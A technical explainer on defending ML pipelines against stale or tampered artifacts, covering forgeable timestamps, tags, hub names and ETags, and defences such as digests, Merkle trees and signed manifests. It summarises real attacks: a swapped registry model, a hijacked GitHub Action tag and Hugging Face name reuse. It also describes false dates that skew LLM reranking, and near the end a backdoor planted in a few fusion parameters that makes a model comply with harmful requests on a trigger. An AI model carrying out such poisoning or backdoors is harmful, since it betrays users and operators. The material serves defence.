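# How stale or tampered stored data gets accepted by model pipelines, and how to prevent it

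## Stored artifacts, the attacker and the basic tools

A model pipeline is a chain of programs that turns raw material, such as documents or customer records, into data that a machine-learning model can use, or into the model itself. Most of these programs save their output, and the next program reads the saved copy. An artifact is a stored file or record that a later program reads. A derived artifact is one that a program computed from other artifacts.

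Reusing saved work makes pipelines faster, but a saved artifact can be stale because its source material has changed, or someone may have tampered with it. In both cases, the file is still where the next program expects it, so the program needs a way to check whether to use it. Programs often check metadata, which is data about the artifact such as its name, modification time or version number, because comparing two timestamps takes almost no work and rereading or recomputing the content can take a lot. However, anyone who can write to the storage can easily change the metadata too.

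### Two example pipelines

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers customers' questions from its support handbook. The pipeline first copies the handbook's text from the company wiki, so that later steps use the same copy and don't have to fetch the pages again. It splits the text into chunks of perhaps a few hundred words, so that a search can return the relevant passage instead of the whole handbook. A model then computes an embedding for each chunk, which is a vector of numbers that represents the text. Similar texts have nearby vectors. The embeddings go into an index, a data structure for finding the vectors nearest to the question's vector without comparing it with every one. A language model reads the chunks that the search returns and writes the answer. The pipeline may also store that answer under a cache key, which the cache uses to decide whether a stored result answers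 a new request.

Everything after the source text is derived from it, so the company could in principle recompute all of it for every question, running the embedding model over the entire handbook and rebuilding the index before each reply. Storing the results avoids this work, and caching answers also avoids the call to the language model. But an error in one stored artifact carries over to everything derived from it. If the refund period in the handbook changes and the stored chunk does not, the chunk, its embedding, the index and the cached answer will be consistent with one another but wrong.

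The second pipeline fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. It starts from raw records, such as past support conversations. Programs remove duplicates and personal details, people review what is left, and the pipeline stores the approved records as a dataset, split into files called shards so that several machines can read at once. Training goes through the shards, often more than once, and periodically saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model's parameters, so that a crash does not force it to start over. The finished model goes into a model registry, a catalogue of models ready for use, from which other systems can load it without repeating the training. With enough computing time, machines can redo most of this work but not the human review, so the approved dataset is probably the artifact that most needs protection.

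### The attacker

The attacker considered here can write to the artifacts' storage or metadata but does not control the program that reads them. Recent work on protecting model files makes similar assumptions. *Sentry* (2025), which describes a system for checking artifacts as they load, covers tampering in transit, on the user's own storage and at a compromised distribution hub, but assumes that the machines that sign and verify are secure. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026), a Python library that checks saved models before loading them, also excludes attackers who can replace the checking code. Some exclusion of this kind is unavoidable, because an attacker who controls the program can make it report that every check passed.

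Attackers who fit that definition can have very different levels of access. Some can change only metadata. For example, someone who can edit a catalogue table, but not the files it lists, could point the label "latest" at an old index. An attacker with access to both content and metadata can also rewrite the files and give them whatever names, times and recorded digests the pipeline expects. The most dangerous attacker is one who holds the signing key, the secret the organisation uses to mark artifacts as approved, because that attacker can approve forgeries.

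Attackers often gain write access by first stealing a credential. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes attacks on model-training infrastructure by IBM's X-Force Red, a team that simulates intruders for its clients. It lists shared drives, internal wikis, workstations, public GitHub accounts and phishing among the common sources of credentials. In one scenario, the intruders went from a phishing email to a data scientist's workstation, then to an online notebook where the data scientist had left the password to a model-tracking server in plain text.

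In another scenario, the stolen keys allowed reading and writing in Amazon's file storage, but only reading in SageMaker, the Amazon platform that holds the model registry. That was enough to replace a registered model's files. The registry entry still pointed to the same location, which now held different files. Recording a digest in the registry at approval and comparing it with the files at loading would have exposed the swap, because those keys could not edit the registry. Datasets are exposed in the same way. Hawkins and Thompson's *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* includes direct changes to a training dataset among the attacks possible with stolen platform credentials.

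An attacker who can write to storage can take control of the program that reads it more easily than it might seem. The model that X-Force Red replaced used pickle, a Python file format that can run code while a program loads it, so the swapped file gave the attackers a command line on the machine that served the model. Any check therefore has to finish before loading begins, as it does in Dhekne's library. In a different scenario, a stolen token let the intruders edit the training code itself, and a check on stored data doesn't help there if they can delete it.

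### Digests, signatures and manifests

A cryptographic hash function takes any sequence of bytes and returns a short, fixed-length output called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 32 bytes whether the input is a single chunk or an entire model. The same bytes always give the same digest, and changing one bit gives a completely different one.

This protects against attackers as well as disk errors because an attacker cannot feasibly find a different file with the same digest as an approved one (second-preimage resistance), or create two files that share a digest (collision resistance). Collision resistance matters when the attacker supplies the file for approval, because a contributor with a colliding pair could submit the harmless file and later replace it with the other.

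Checking a digest requires reading the whole file. In Dhekne's benchmark, verification took 0.032 seconds for 10 MiB and 3.334 seconds for 1 GiB, or about 307 MiB per second for the larger file. At that rate, a single process would need almost an hour to verify a 1 TiB dataset. That is tolerable before a training run but far too slow before every answer to a customer, which partly explains why pipelines fall back on timestamps.

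A digest also helps only if the attacker cannot change it. If it is stored with the file, whoever replaces the file can replace the digest too. A signature solves this problem. The approver keeps a private key and shares a matching public key. A signing algorithm uses the private key and the approved bytes to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the bytes. Some systems, including Dhekne's, instead use a keyed hash called an HMAC, where the approver and verifier share one secret. An HMAC is simpler to set up, but anyone who can check an approval can also forge one.

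A model or dataset usually consists of many files, and separate signatures on each would not show which files belong together. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, recommends a signed manifest that lists each artifact in the set with its digest and version. The verifier checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the digests of the files on disk and compares them with the list.

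### A Merkle tree with four files

A manifest for a million files contains a million digests, about 32 MB, and a program that wants to check one file needs the whole list. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the digests together in pairs until only one, the root, remains. The approver signs the root. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs of website certificates, define the two kinds of digest in the tree as follows, where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining bytes end to end:

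- for a file: H(0x00 ‖ file)
- for a pair: H(0x01 ‖ left digest ‖ right digest)

Real digests are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy hash on four files containing the numbers 12, 24, 35 and 46. Hashing a file means multiplying its number by 7, adding 3 and keeping the last two digits. Hashing a pair means adding 3 times the left digest, 7 times the right digest and 1, then keeping the last two digits.

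```
              18              root
           /      \
        59          20        pairs
       /  \        /  \
     87    71    48    25     file digests
      |     |     |     |
     12    24    35    46     files
```

The first file gives 7 × 12 + 3 = 87. The second gives 171, which reduces to 71. Combining these two values gives 3 × 87 + 7 × 71 + 1 = 759, which reduces to 59. The right-hand pair gives 20 by the same rule, so the root is 3 × 59 + 7 × 20 + 1 = 318, which reduces to 18.

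If an attacker changes the third file from 35 to 36, its digest becomes 55, the pair above it becomes 41 and the root becomes 65. A verifier that holds the signed root 18 rejects the file.

To check the third file alone, the verifier needs that file, the root and two other digests: 25, its neighbour, and 59, the pair on the other side. It computes 48 from the file, combines 48 with 25 to get 20, and combines 59 with 20 to get 18. It never touches the other three files. Each doubling of the number of files adds one digest to this proof, so about a million files need 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. (The toy hash has only a hundred possible outputs, so anyone could find a substitute file in moments.)

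Without the prefixes 0x00 and 0x01, an attacker could join the first two file digests end to end and present the result as a file. Its hash would equal the digest of the first pair. Doing the same with the last two digests would yield a two-file dataset with the same root as the genuine four-file one.

One signature per release also makes it easier to change the signature algorithm, and the need to change it has become more pressing. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum algorithms, which should withstand quantum computers. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the widely used signature scheme Ed25519, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because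 earlier NSA guidance already included the larger keys that the advisory still allows. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports officials saying that recent advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda and Hurst still favour moving faster, and the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) had already recommended quantum-resistant signatures for training datasets. A new pipeline therefore has little reason to start with Ed25519. The advisory concerns public-key algorithms, so it gives no reason to replace SHA-256 digests.

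### Five questions about stored data

Dhekne ran eight tests that show where these tools fail. The table sorts the tests by the access each would require. "Signed" here means authenticated with an HMAC.

| Access | Change to the stored data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Digest edited in an unsigned manifest | Rejected |
| Metadata only | Model description edited in an unsigned manifest | Accepted |
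| Content and metadata | Model changed, manifest left alone | Rejected |
| Content and metadata | Model and unsigned manifest both replaced | Accepted |
| Content and metadata | Signed pair replaced by an unsigned pair | Rejected |
| Content and metadata | New pair signed with an untrusted key | Rejected |
| Content and metadata | Older signed pair put back | Accepted |
| Signing key | New pair signed with the trusted key | Accepted |

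Dhekne predicted all eight results from the design, so they say nothing about how often such a tool would catch real attacks. They do show that "verified" can mean several different things. A program that reads stored data has five separate questions to answer:

1. Are these the approved bytes? This is integrity, and a digest from a source the attacker cannot alter settles it.
2. Who approved them? A signature ties the approval to a key. Someone still has to decide which keys to trust.
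3. Are they the newest approved version? This is freshness. A digest or signature alone cannot establish it, because an old version keeps its valid signature.
4. Do they belong together? An attacker might combine March's index with April's chunks, both genuine, in a mix-and-match attack. A signed manifest that covers the whole release prevents this.
5. Were they computed from the inputs they claim? An approved signer can sign an embedding that does not match its text. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), a study of this gap, separates the two matters: signatures identify who wrote a stored vector, and recomputation shows whether it fits the text.

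None of the five checks whether the approved content is good. *AIBoMGen* (2026), which presents a system that hashes and signs training outputs, acknowledges that a poisoned but validly formatted dataset would pass the system's checks.

The third question is easy to overlook because data that fails it can still look valid. Suppose the company signs release 41 of its handbook index, which gives a refund period of 60 days. A month later it cuts the period to 30 days and signs release 42. An attacker who can write to the storage but has no signing key copies the files, manifest and signature of release 41 over the new ones. Every digest matches and the signature is genuine, so the assistant loads the old index and again gives the refund period as 60 days. This is a rollback attack, the replay that Dhekne's library accepted. In a freeze attack, the attacker would get the same result without changing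 any files, by preventing release 42 from arriving.

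## Timestamps, names and version labels an attacker can forge

In the rollback example, the assistant loaded release 41 only because its files were in the folder for the current release, and the attacker could write to that folder. Pipelines accept most stored artifacts because of a similar value, such as a time, a name or a number in a file name. Anyone protecting a pipeline has to identify that value for each artifact and find out who can change it.

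### Taking the inventory

1. List every artifact that a program reads, along with the program that reads it. Include code and models that the pipeline downloads from outside.
2. In each program, find the condition that decides between reusing the artifact and rebuilding or downloading it again. This is often a library's default, so it may not appear in the company's own code.
3. Write down the value that the condition depends on and where the pipeline keeps it.
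4. List everyone who can change that value, including automated accounts and people outside the company.
5. On a test copy, change the artifact's content, put the old value back and run the pipeline. If the run succeeds, no other check protects the artifact.

An artifact needs attention if the list in step 4 includes anyone who should not be able to approve a new version. The table shows the result for the two example pipelines, assuming fairly ordinary designs.

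| Artifact | What makes it count as current | Who can change that |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the handbook | "Last edited" time on the wiki page | Anyone who can edit the page |
| Chunks | Time and size of the handbook copy match the last run | Anyone who can write to the copy's folder |
| Embeddings | An entry exists under the chunk's ID | Any program that can write to the embedding database |
| Index | The label "latest" in a catalogue table | Anyone who can edit the table |
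| Cached answer | Cache key and expiry time | Any program that can write to the cache |
| Training code | Git tag | Anyone who can push to the repository |
| Base model | Account and model name on a public hub | The account's owner, or whoever registers the name later |
| Dataset shards | The storage service's label matches the last download | Anyone who can write to the storage |
| Checkpoint | Highest step number in a file name | Anyone who can write to the checkpoint folder |
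| Registered model | Storage location in the registry entry | Registry editors, and anyone who can write to that location |

The last row is the weakness that X-Force Red used to replace a registered model.

### File times and sizes

Python's bytecode cache is a typical example of using file times and sizes to check stored data. When a program imports a module, Python compiles the source text into bytecode, which the interpreter can run directly, and saves it so that the next import can skip the compilation. *PEP 552* (Peterson, 2017), a design document for Python 3.7, describes the saved file's header, which holds a number for the bytecode format and the source file's modification time and size. At the next import, Python compares the recorded time and size with the source file's. If they match, it runs the saved bytecode without reading the source.

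Suppose the chunking step in the handbook pipeline used the same check. Changing the refund period from 60 to 30 days leaves the file size the same, so only the modification time would reveal the edit. But a file's owner can set its modification time to any value. An attacker with access only to metadata could wait for the company's edit and restore the earlier modification time, and the pipeline would keep using the old chunks, which state the 60-day period. An attacker who can write to the chunks wouldn't need to forge the time, because the check covers only the source file.

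The check can also fail without an attacker. Bayer (2017) reported in *SourceLoader uses stale bytecode in case of equal mtime seconds* that Python can run old bytecode after two edits of equal length within one second, because the header leaves out fractions of a second. Nick Coghlan, a Python developer, replied that people rarely edit that fast and that the problem would most likely affect test servers that reload code after every automatic save. But programs can easily write files that fast, and they write most of the files in a model pipeline. Bayer's first fix would have needed an extra file-system query per import, which the developers wanted to avoid. They came to favour a fix with less overhead, in which Python would not save bytecode in the same second as the source's last edit. The report was still open in June 2021.

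Python at least requires the two times to be equal. Some tools rebuild only when the source is newer than the derived file, so they miss a source file restored from a backup with an older timestamp.

Peterson's proposal added a type of bytecode file whose header holds a 64-bit hash of the source instead of a timestamp and size. In "checked" mode, Python hashes the source at each import and compares the result with the header. In "unchecked" mode, Python loads the bytecode without reading the source. This mode relies on something else, such as a Linux distribution's package manager, to keep the bytecode matched to the source. The main aim was reproducible builds, in which the same source always produces the same bytes, and Peterson writes that "Security of the hash is not a concern".

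This hash does not protect against an attacker. It uses a fixed, public key, so anyone can compute it, and its 64-bit output is short enough for an ordinary computer to find collisions. More importantly, it covers the source but not the bytecode, so someone who can write to the cache can put any bytecode under a header with the correct hash. Checked mode therefore guards against stale bytecode, but preventing tampering requires restricting who can write to the cache or recompiling from verified source.

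Timestamps remain Python's default because hashing every source file takes longer than looking up its timestamp. In the mailing-list discussion of *PEP 552*, Peterson acknowledged not having measured the difference, which would depend on factors such as disk speed. A team whose pipeline reads a few hundred small source files might find the extra time acceptable.

### Names that someone can move

Git, the version-control system behind most code and model hubs, identifies each saved state of a project, called a commit, by a hash of the files, the commit message and the previous commit. Changing any file therefore changes the hash. A branch is a name that moves to the newest commit each time someone adds one. A tag, such as v2.1, normally stays on one commit, but people with write access can usually move it. Pinning an artifact means referring to it by its digest or exact revision, which in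 Git is the commit hash, instead of by a name that someone can redirect.

In March 2025 an attacker reached thousands of projects at once by moving the version tags of tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub Action, which is a reusable step that developers add to their automated build and test workflows. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-30066 Detail*, the attacker pointed the tags from v1 to v45.0.7 at one malicious commit. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the attacker disguised the commit as the work of a bot that updates dependencies and added it to a genuine request from that bot, which the repository merged automatically.

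Workflows that used those tags then ran the attacker's code, though the workflows themselves had not changed. The code read secrets from memory and printed them in the workflow logs, which were public for many projects. Over 23,000 repositories were affected, according to GitHub's advisory, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. In its alert *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA told organisations to find every project that had used the action between 12 and 15 March and replace any exposed keys and tokens.

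*tj-actions/changed-files GitHub Action Compromise*, from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's TAG Security group, attributes the spread to users relying on tags instead of commit hashes. A workflow pinned to an earlier commit would have kept running the earlier code. However, many teams use bots to update their pins, and a bot that followed the newest tag on 14 March would have pinned the malicious commit. Unless someone reviews each new commit before the pipeline adopts it, a pin gives little more protection than a tag.

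An account name on a model hub can also pass to a new owner. Developers usually load a model from Hugging Face, a hub for sharing models and datasets, by its account name and model name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that after an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the old name and upload a different model at the same address. If the original model disappeared with the account, programs that load it fail for a while, and someone may investigate. If the model was instead transferred to another organisation, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so existing code keeps working. If the old owner then deletes its account and an attacker registers the name, the redirect stops and the same code loads the attacker's model without interruption.

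Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42 tried this on Google's Vertex AI, which lets customers deploy models from Hugging Face. Vertex AI still offered several models whose authors had deleted their accounts, with a green tick showing that Google had verified them for deployment. The researchers registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model containing hidden code. When Vertex AI deployed it, they gained access to the container that ran the model. The tick was tied to the name, but the files under that name had changed since Google checked them. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry.

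After the researchers' report in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models with missing authors and blocking their deployment. That September, Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the wider risk remained. They had found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. Such names also appeared in default settings and example notebooks, so an inventory should cover those too.

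Pinning to a commit also protects against this attack, because a newly registered account does not contain that commit and the download fails. The failed download still stops the pipeline, which is one reason to keep a verified copy in the company's own storage, as Saraf and Balassiano recommend for production systems.

### ETags in cloud storage

Amazon's S3 storage gives each stored file a label called an ETag. A program can save the ETag and later check whether it has changed, which is much faster than downloading the file again. People can easily mistake the ETag for a digest of the content because it sometimes is one. According to *Object*, a page in AWS's technical reference, the ETag is the file's MD5 digest if the file was uploaded in a single request, either without encryption or with keys that S3 manages. It is not the MD5 digest under some other encryption settings, or for any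 file uploaded in several parts. Amazon's web console uploads files in parts once they exceed 16 MB, so most dataset shards and model files uploaded through the console would have ETags that are not MD5 digests of their content.

For a file uploaded in *n* parts, S3 computes the ETag as follows, according to AWS's *Checking object integrity for data uploads in Amazon S3*:

MD5( MD5(part 1) ‖ MD5(part 2) ‖ … ‖ MD5(part *n*) ), followed by a dash and the number *n*

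A file's ETag in S3 depends on where the uploading program splits the file. In Classmethod's *I checked the ETag and SHA-256 of a file uploaded to S3*, the same 20 MiB file received an ETag starting with 8f4e33f3 when uploaded whole and one starting with 5452e556 and ending in "-3" when uploaded in three parts. The recorded SHA-256 values also differed, because S3 computes a multipart upload's SHA-256 from the digests of its parts. The only whole-file checksums S3 offers for multipart uploads are CRCs, which detect accidental damage, but an attacker can easily create a different file with the same CRC. Copying a file within S3 can also change its recorded checksum. A pipeline that treats every such change as tampering will produce false alarms, and its operators may start ignoring them.

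An ETag can show that a file has changed since the last download, but not whether anyone approved the change, and this is a bigger problem than false alarms. S3 computes the ETag from whatever someone uploads, so when an attacker replaces a dataset shard, the shard gets a new, valid ETag. The pipeline treats the changed ETag as an update and downloads the attacker's file.

A better check is a SHA-256 digest that the company computes before the upload and stores separately from the file. S3 can also keep old versions of a file and give each a unique ID, according to AWS's command-line reference. If the registry entry in X-Force Red's attack had included the approved version's ID, the registry would have kept loading that version, because the replacement would have had a different ID. The company would have to pay to store old versions and would also have to prevent attackers from deleting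 them.

### Dates in the text

Some pipelines use a language model to rerank search results, sorting the retrieved passages by how well they answer the question. The model reads any date in a passage as part of the text, and whoever wrote the passage could have put any date there. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether false dates change the order.

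The experiment used 129 search queries from two public test collections and seven models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. Each model first reranked the top 100 passages for a query. The researchers then added a line with a false publication date to every passage. The passage in last place got 1 January 2025, the one above it got the same day in 2024, and so on up to 1926 for the passage in first place. The model then reranked the list again.

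With every model, the passages in the top ten became newer on average. The shift ranged from 0.8 years for Qwen2.5-72B on one collection to 4.8 years for LLaMA3-8B on the other. A typical passage moved only about two to five places, but one moved 95. Larger models were generally less affected.

These figures probably overstate the influence of the dates. The passages initially ranked in the top ten had the ten oldest dates, so replacing any of them would have made the top ten newer. Fang and colleagues don't report a second reranking without dates, which would have shown how much the models reshuffle passages anyway.

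Their other experiment gives better evidence. Four of the models chose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again with the passages in the same order. The models switched to the other passage in 9% to 25% of cases on average. Some of those switches could have come from adding any text at all, since the passages were so closely matched. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the effect may well be larger or smaller in current ones.

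Even a small effect would matter to a company whose search covers pages that outsiders can edit, because anyone can write a recent date. A digest doesn't help if the false date was already there when the company approved the page. It is safer to remove dates from the text the reranker sees and let ordinary code filter by a date the pipeline recorded itself. But some questions depend on dates in the text, and those need separate handling.

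### Version numbers

Retrieval can pick the wrong version even when every version label is correct. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the machine-learning library PyTorch, which added a setting called `bias` to one of its components in version 2.1. For a question about this setting in version 2.0, an ordinary embedding search ranked the 2.0 page last of seven. The pages for different versions are nearly identical, and the "2.0" in the question has little effect on its embedding. The later pages also describe the setting, so they match the question better than the correct page.

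Stuhlmann and colleagues wrote 869 questions about 882 versions of software documents and tested several retrieval systems with four language models. With ordinary retrieval, 34% to 58% of the answers were correct, depending on the model. With VersionRAG, their own system, 84% to 94% were correct. VersionRAG identifies which document and version a question concerns, then searches only the text with that label. It also compares consecutive versions in advance and stores the differences, because there may be no single page that records when a feature appeared.

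Most of the gain came from a simple filter on document and version. With one of the models, ordinary retrieval scored 40.5%, the filter alone scored 85.5%, and the full system scored 94.4%. The stored differences helped almost entirely with questions about changes. The test deliberately included several types of question in roughly equal numbers, so a support assistant that gets few questions about changes might do nearly as well with the filter alone.

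Filtering by version also makes the version label more valuable to an attacker. In ordinary retrieval, a mislabelled page is still ranked against the others, but with a filter, only pages with the right label can reach the model. VersionRAG reads labels from file names or from a "Version:" line in the document, where these exist. An attacker who could rename files could present last year's refund policy as this year's.

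Dates cannot replace version labels. Stuhlmann and colleagues point out that Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day, and that the documentation for 3.6.15 is more recent than that for 3.8.10. When a project maintains several versions at once, there may be no single newest one, and someone has to decide which version the assistant should use.

Missing versions cause a different error. Stuhlmann and colleagues kept only 26% of the versions and asked when particular changes had happened. The share of answers naming the right version fell from 82% to 20%, but 85% correctly placed the change between two remaining versions. An attacker who withholds releases could cause the same kind of error, producing wrong answers that are consistent with everything in the index.

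### Choosing a replacement

A timestamp, name or version label that identifies an artifact should be replaced with a value computed from the content, such as a digest or a commit hash. If it selects the current version, a digest is not enough, and the choice has to come from a record that only approvers can change, such as a signed manifest. In either case, people who can write to the artifact should not be able to write to the record of its expected hash or current version.

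| Weak value | Replacement | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| File time and size | SHA-256 digest | Reading the whole file |
| Branch or tag | Full commit hash | Reviewing every update |
| Name on a public hub | Commit hash and a private copy | Storage, and updates that no longer arrive automatically |
| ETag | SHA-256 digest computed before upload | Reading the file again after download |
| "Latest" label or highest number | Release named in a signed manifest | Approving each release and protecting the key |
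| Date in a passage | Date recorded by the pipeline | Separate handling for questions about dates |
| Version in a file name | Version recorded in a signed manifest | Labelling every document at approval |

Timestamps are still useful for noticing ordinary edits. A pipeline can use them to start a rebuild within seconds of an edit, and save the digest checks for when it publishes an index or begins a training run. A server that runs for weeks between such checks should either check each file's digest when loading it or load only from storage that attackers cannot write to.

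## Verifying content with digests and signed manifests

Digests are simple to record and compare, but small mistakes can defeat the check. A verifier can compute digests correctly and still accept a tampered release if it skips a file, trusts the wrong key, or checks a different copy from the one the program loads.

### Building and checking a manifest

The company in the handbook example could protect each release of its index like this:

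1. List every file in the release by its path within the release folder. Include configuration files and anything else that affects how programs read the data. Leave out links to files elsewhere, because their targets can change.
2. Compute the SHA-256 digest of each file on the machine that produced it. Hashing a copy from shared storage would approve whatever is there by then.
3. Write the paths, digests and release number into a manifest, in one canonical form.
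4. Sign the manifest with a private key that no storage account can reach.
5. Give the verifying program the public key by a separate route, such as its own deployment settings.
6. When loading a release, check the manifest's signature before acting on anything in it.
7. Compare the list with the folder. Stop if a listed file is missing or if the folder contains an unlisted one.
8. Recompute every digest and stop if any differs. Only then let a program parse the files.

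Step 3 needs a canonical form because a signature covers exact bytes, and two programs can write the same list with different spacing or in a different order. Dhekne's library, Modelstamp, sorts the field names and omits optional spaces before it authenticates a manifest. Step 6 comes before the others because a manifest can affect how the model is loaded. Modelstamp's manifests record which Python loader to use, so a program that trusted an unchecked manifest would let an attacker choose the loader.

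The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as early as possible, since an insider could change it between the end of training and publication. It also allows an exception to step 7 when a model hub offers the same model in several file formats. A user who loads only one format needs to verify only the files in that format, but the program must be unable to open the other files.

Publishing a release can cause false alarms. Most file systems cannot replace a data file and its manifest in a single operation, so a program that reads between the two writes gets a mismatched pair. Modelstamp prepares both files first to keep that interval short. A pipeline can avoid the problem by writing each release to a new folder and announcing it only when the folder is complete.

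### A small manifest and four alterations

Here is a manifest for release 42 of the handbook index, with invented and shortened digests. The line breaks and extra spaces are only for readability.

```
{
  "files": [
    {"path": "chunks.jsonl",   "sha256": "5f1c…", "size": 5914026},
    {"path": "config.json",    "sha256": "c27e…", "size": 412},
    {"path": "embeddings.bin", "sha256": "08ab…", "size": 12288000},
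    {"path": "index.bin",      "sha256": "e94d…", "size": 13107200}
  ],
  "name": "handbook-index",
  "release": 42
}
```

An attacker who can write to the folder but has no signing key could try the four alterations below. The procedure above rejects them all, but each would get past a verifier that takes a particular shortcut.

| Alteration | Why verification fails | Shortcut that would miss it |
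|---|---|---|
| Change "30 days" to "60 days" in `chunks.jsonl` | The digest differs, though the size is the same | Comparing only names and sizes |
| Delete `config.json` | A listed file is missing | Hashing only the files in the folder |
| Add `chunks-2.jsonl` | The folder contains an unlisted file | Hashing only the files on the list |
| Change `chunks.jsonl` and put its new digest in the manifest | The signature no longer matches the manifest | Skipping the signature |

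Missing and extra files can do as much harm as changed ones. If `config.json` is missing, a program might fall back on default settings that suit a different embedding model. A program that reads every chunk file in the folder would load the attacker's added `chunks-2.jsonl` along with the company's text.

If the attacker instead put back all of release 41, including its manifest and signature, every check in the procedure would pass. Preventing that requires a separate check on the release number.

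### Digests stored next to the file

Many downloads come with a digest in a separate file beside them. Checking the download against the digest catches disk errors and incomplete transfers, but it can't rule out tampering if an attacker can replace both files. Signed manifests have the same weakness if the verifier fetches the public key from the folder it is checking, because an attacker can sign a forged manifest with a new key and leave the matching public key there.

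The verifier also has to reject unsigned files, because otherwise an attacker can get a tampered file accepted by deleting its signature. In Modelstamp, giving the verifier a set of trusted keys makes signatures mandatory. A team that has just introduced signing may still need to use old artifacts that have no signature. Keeping a fixed list of digests for the old artifacts that are still allowed, in a place only approvers can edit, is safer than accepting all unsigned files for a while.

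### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

A team can use an existing manifest format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), instead of designing its own. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes the format. One OMS signature covers a whole set of files, and the publisher stores it in a separate file alongside the model. The Coalition for Secure AI prefers a separate file because putting the signature inside the model would require changing every model format.

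An OMS signature file has three layers, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes from the inside out:

- The manifest, which links each file to its digest. It uses the format of in-toto, a system for recording the steps that produced a piece of software.
- An envelope that holds the manifest and its signature together, so that nobody has to keep track of two files.
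- A "bundle" that adds what the verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate.

Publishers can sign with an ordinary key pair, with certificates from their own organisation, or through Sigstore, a public signing service. OpenSSF keeps the hashing scheme and file format the same for all three, so a team could start with a key pair and switch methods later without redesigning its manifests.

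The format can also cover datasets. In the conference talk *From Model to Trust*, Maruseac (2025), a member of Google's open-source security team, proposed recording models, datasets and related files in a single manifest. A company that discovered a poisoned dataset could then look up which models it had trained on that data, perhaps before deploying them. In the fine-tuning pipeline, the manifest would list the approved shards along with the finished model. It would show that the signer had linked them, but not that the training program had read those shards.

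Publishers have adopted OMS faster than users have. The chip maker NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that teams still have to set up verification by hand for the models their servers download. The closest it found to an automatic check is an add-on for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs in isolated containers. The add-on starts a small container that verifies the model before the main program starts. It does this only for programs that an operator has labelled for checking, so a model would go unverified if the operator forgot the label.

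### What Sigstore's public log adds

With an ordinary key pair, the publisher has to guard the private key for years, and every user has to obtain the right public key. Sigstore removes both tasks. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains, the publisher logs in with an existing identity, such as that of an automated GitHub workflow. A Sigstore service called Fulcio issues a short-lived certificate for that identity. The publisher signs the artifact, and a public log called Rekor records the signature. Users check the certificate and the log entry.

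Even without a long-lived key to steal, an attacker could take over the publisher's account or workflow and sign as the publisher. The log makes this easier to detect because it publicly records each such signature. The publisher can search the log for signatures under its name that it did not make. This only helps if someone does the search, so a team relying on Sigstore should automate it.

A verifier also has to check who signed a file, by comparing the identity in the signing certificate with a list of approved identities. Anyone with a suitable account can obtain a valid Sigstore signature on any file, so a verifier that checks only whether the signature is valid will accept a file signed by an attacker.

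The log shows who signed a file but not where the user got it. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, if a publisher uploads one signed file to two registries, the signatures are identical and don't show which registry supplied a given copy. This hardly matters for the handbook index, because the company cares about the bytes and the signer. The company might still prefer a private key pair to a public log, because the log's entries reveal the signer's identity and when it signs.

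Teams should also ask which signature algorithms a service supports. *Sentry* names ECDSA as an example of an algorithm Sigstore uses, and ECDSA with a 256-bit elliptic curve would have the same suspected weakness as Ed25519.

### Files and parameters that the manifest leaves out

A signature protects only what the manifest lists. *BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much damage an attacker can do through a very small part of a model.

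Their attack targets models that keep some of what they have learned in a large lookup table. For each short sequence of words in the input, the model fetches stored values from the table. A much smaller set of "fusion" parameters then controls how strongly and in what form those values enter the rest of the computation. In some designs, operators can store the table separately from the main model, on cheaper hardware. Fogel and colleagues argue that operators also tend to protect the table less than the main model because they expect to update it often.

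The researchers attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an openly available model with 176 billion parameters, of which 51 billion are in the table. They retrained six fusion tensors (arrays of parameters) containing 0.019% of the model's parameters and left everything else, including the table, unchanged. This gave the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

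They tested the altered model on harmful requests from two public collections, wrapped in a standard prompt meant to get around refusals. With the trigger, it complied with 47.8% of the requests from one collection and 64.0% from the other. Without the trigger, it complied with 0.9% and 0%, respectively. The original model complied with at most 3.5%, even with the trigger.

Ordinary testing would probably not have revealed the change. On 100 harmless factual questions, one of the altered models answered 84 correctly and the original answered 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

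Hashing only the table would have missed the attack because no entry had changed, and hashing only the main part of the model would have missed it too. In a much smaller test model, retraining only the fusion parameters made the attack work on 90.3% of inputs with the trigger. Also changing 72 rows of the table raised this only to 96.6%, so an attacker gains little by changing the table too.

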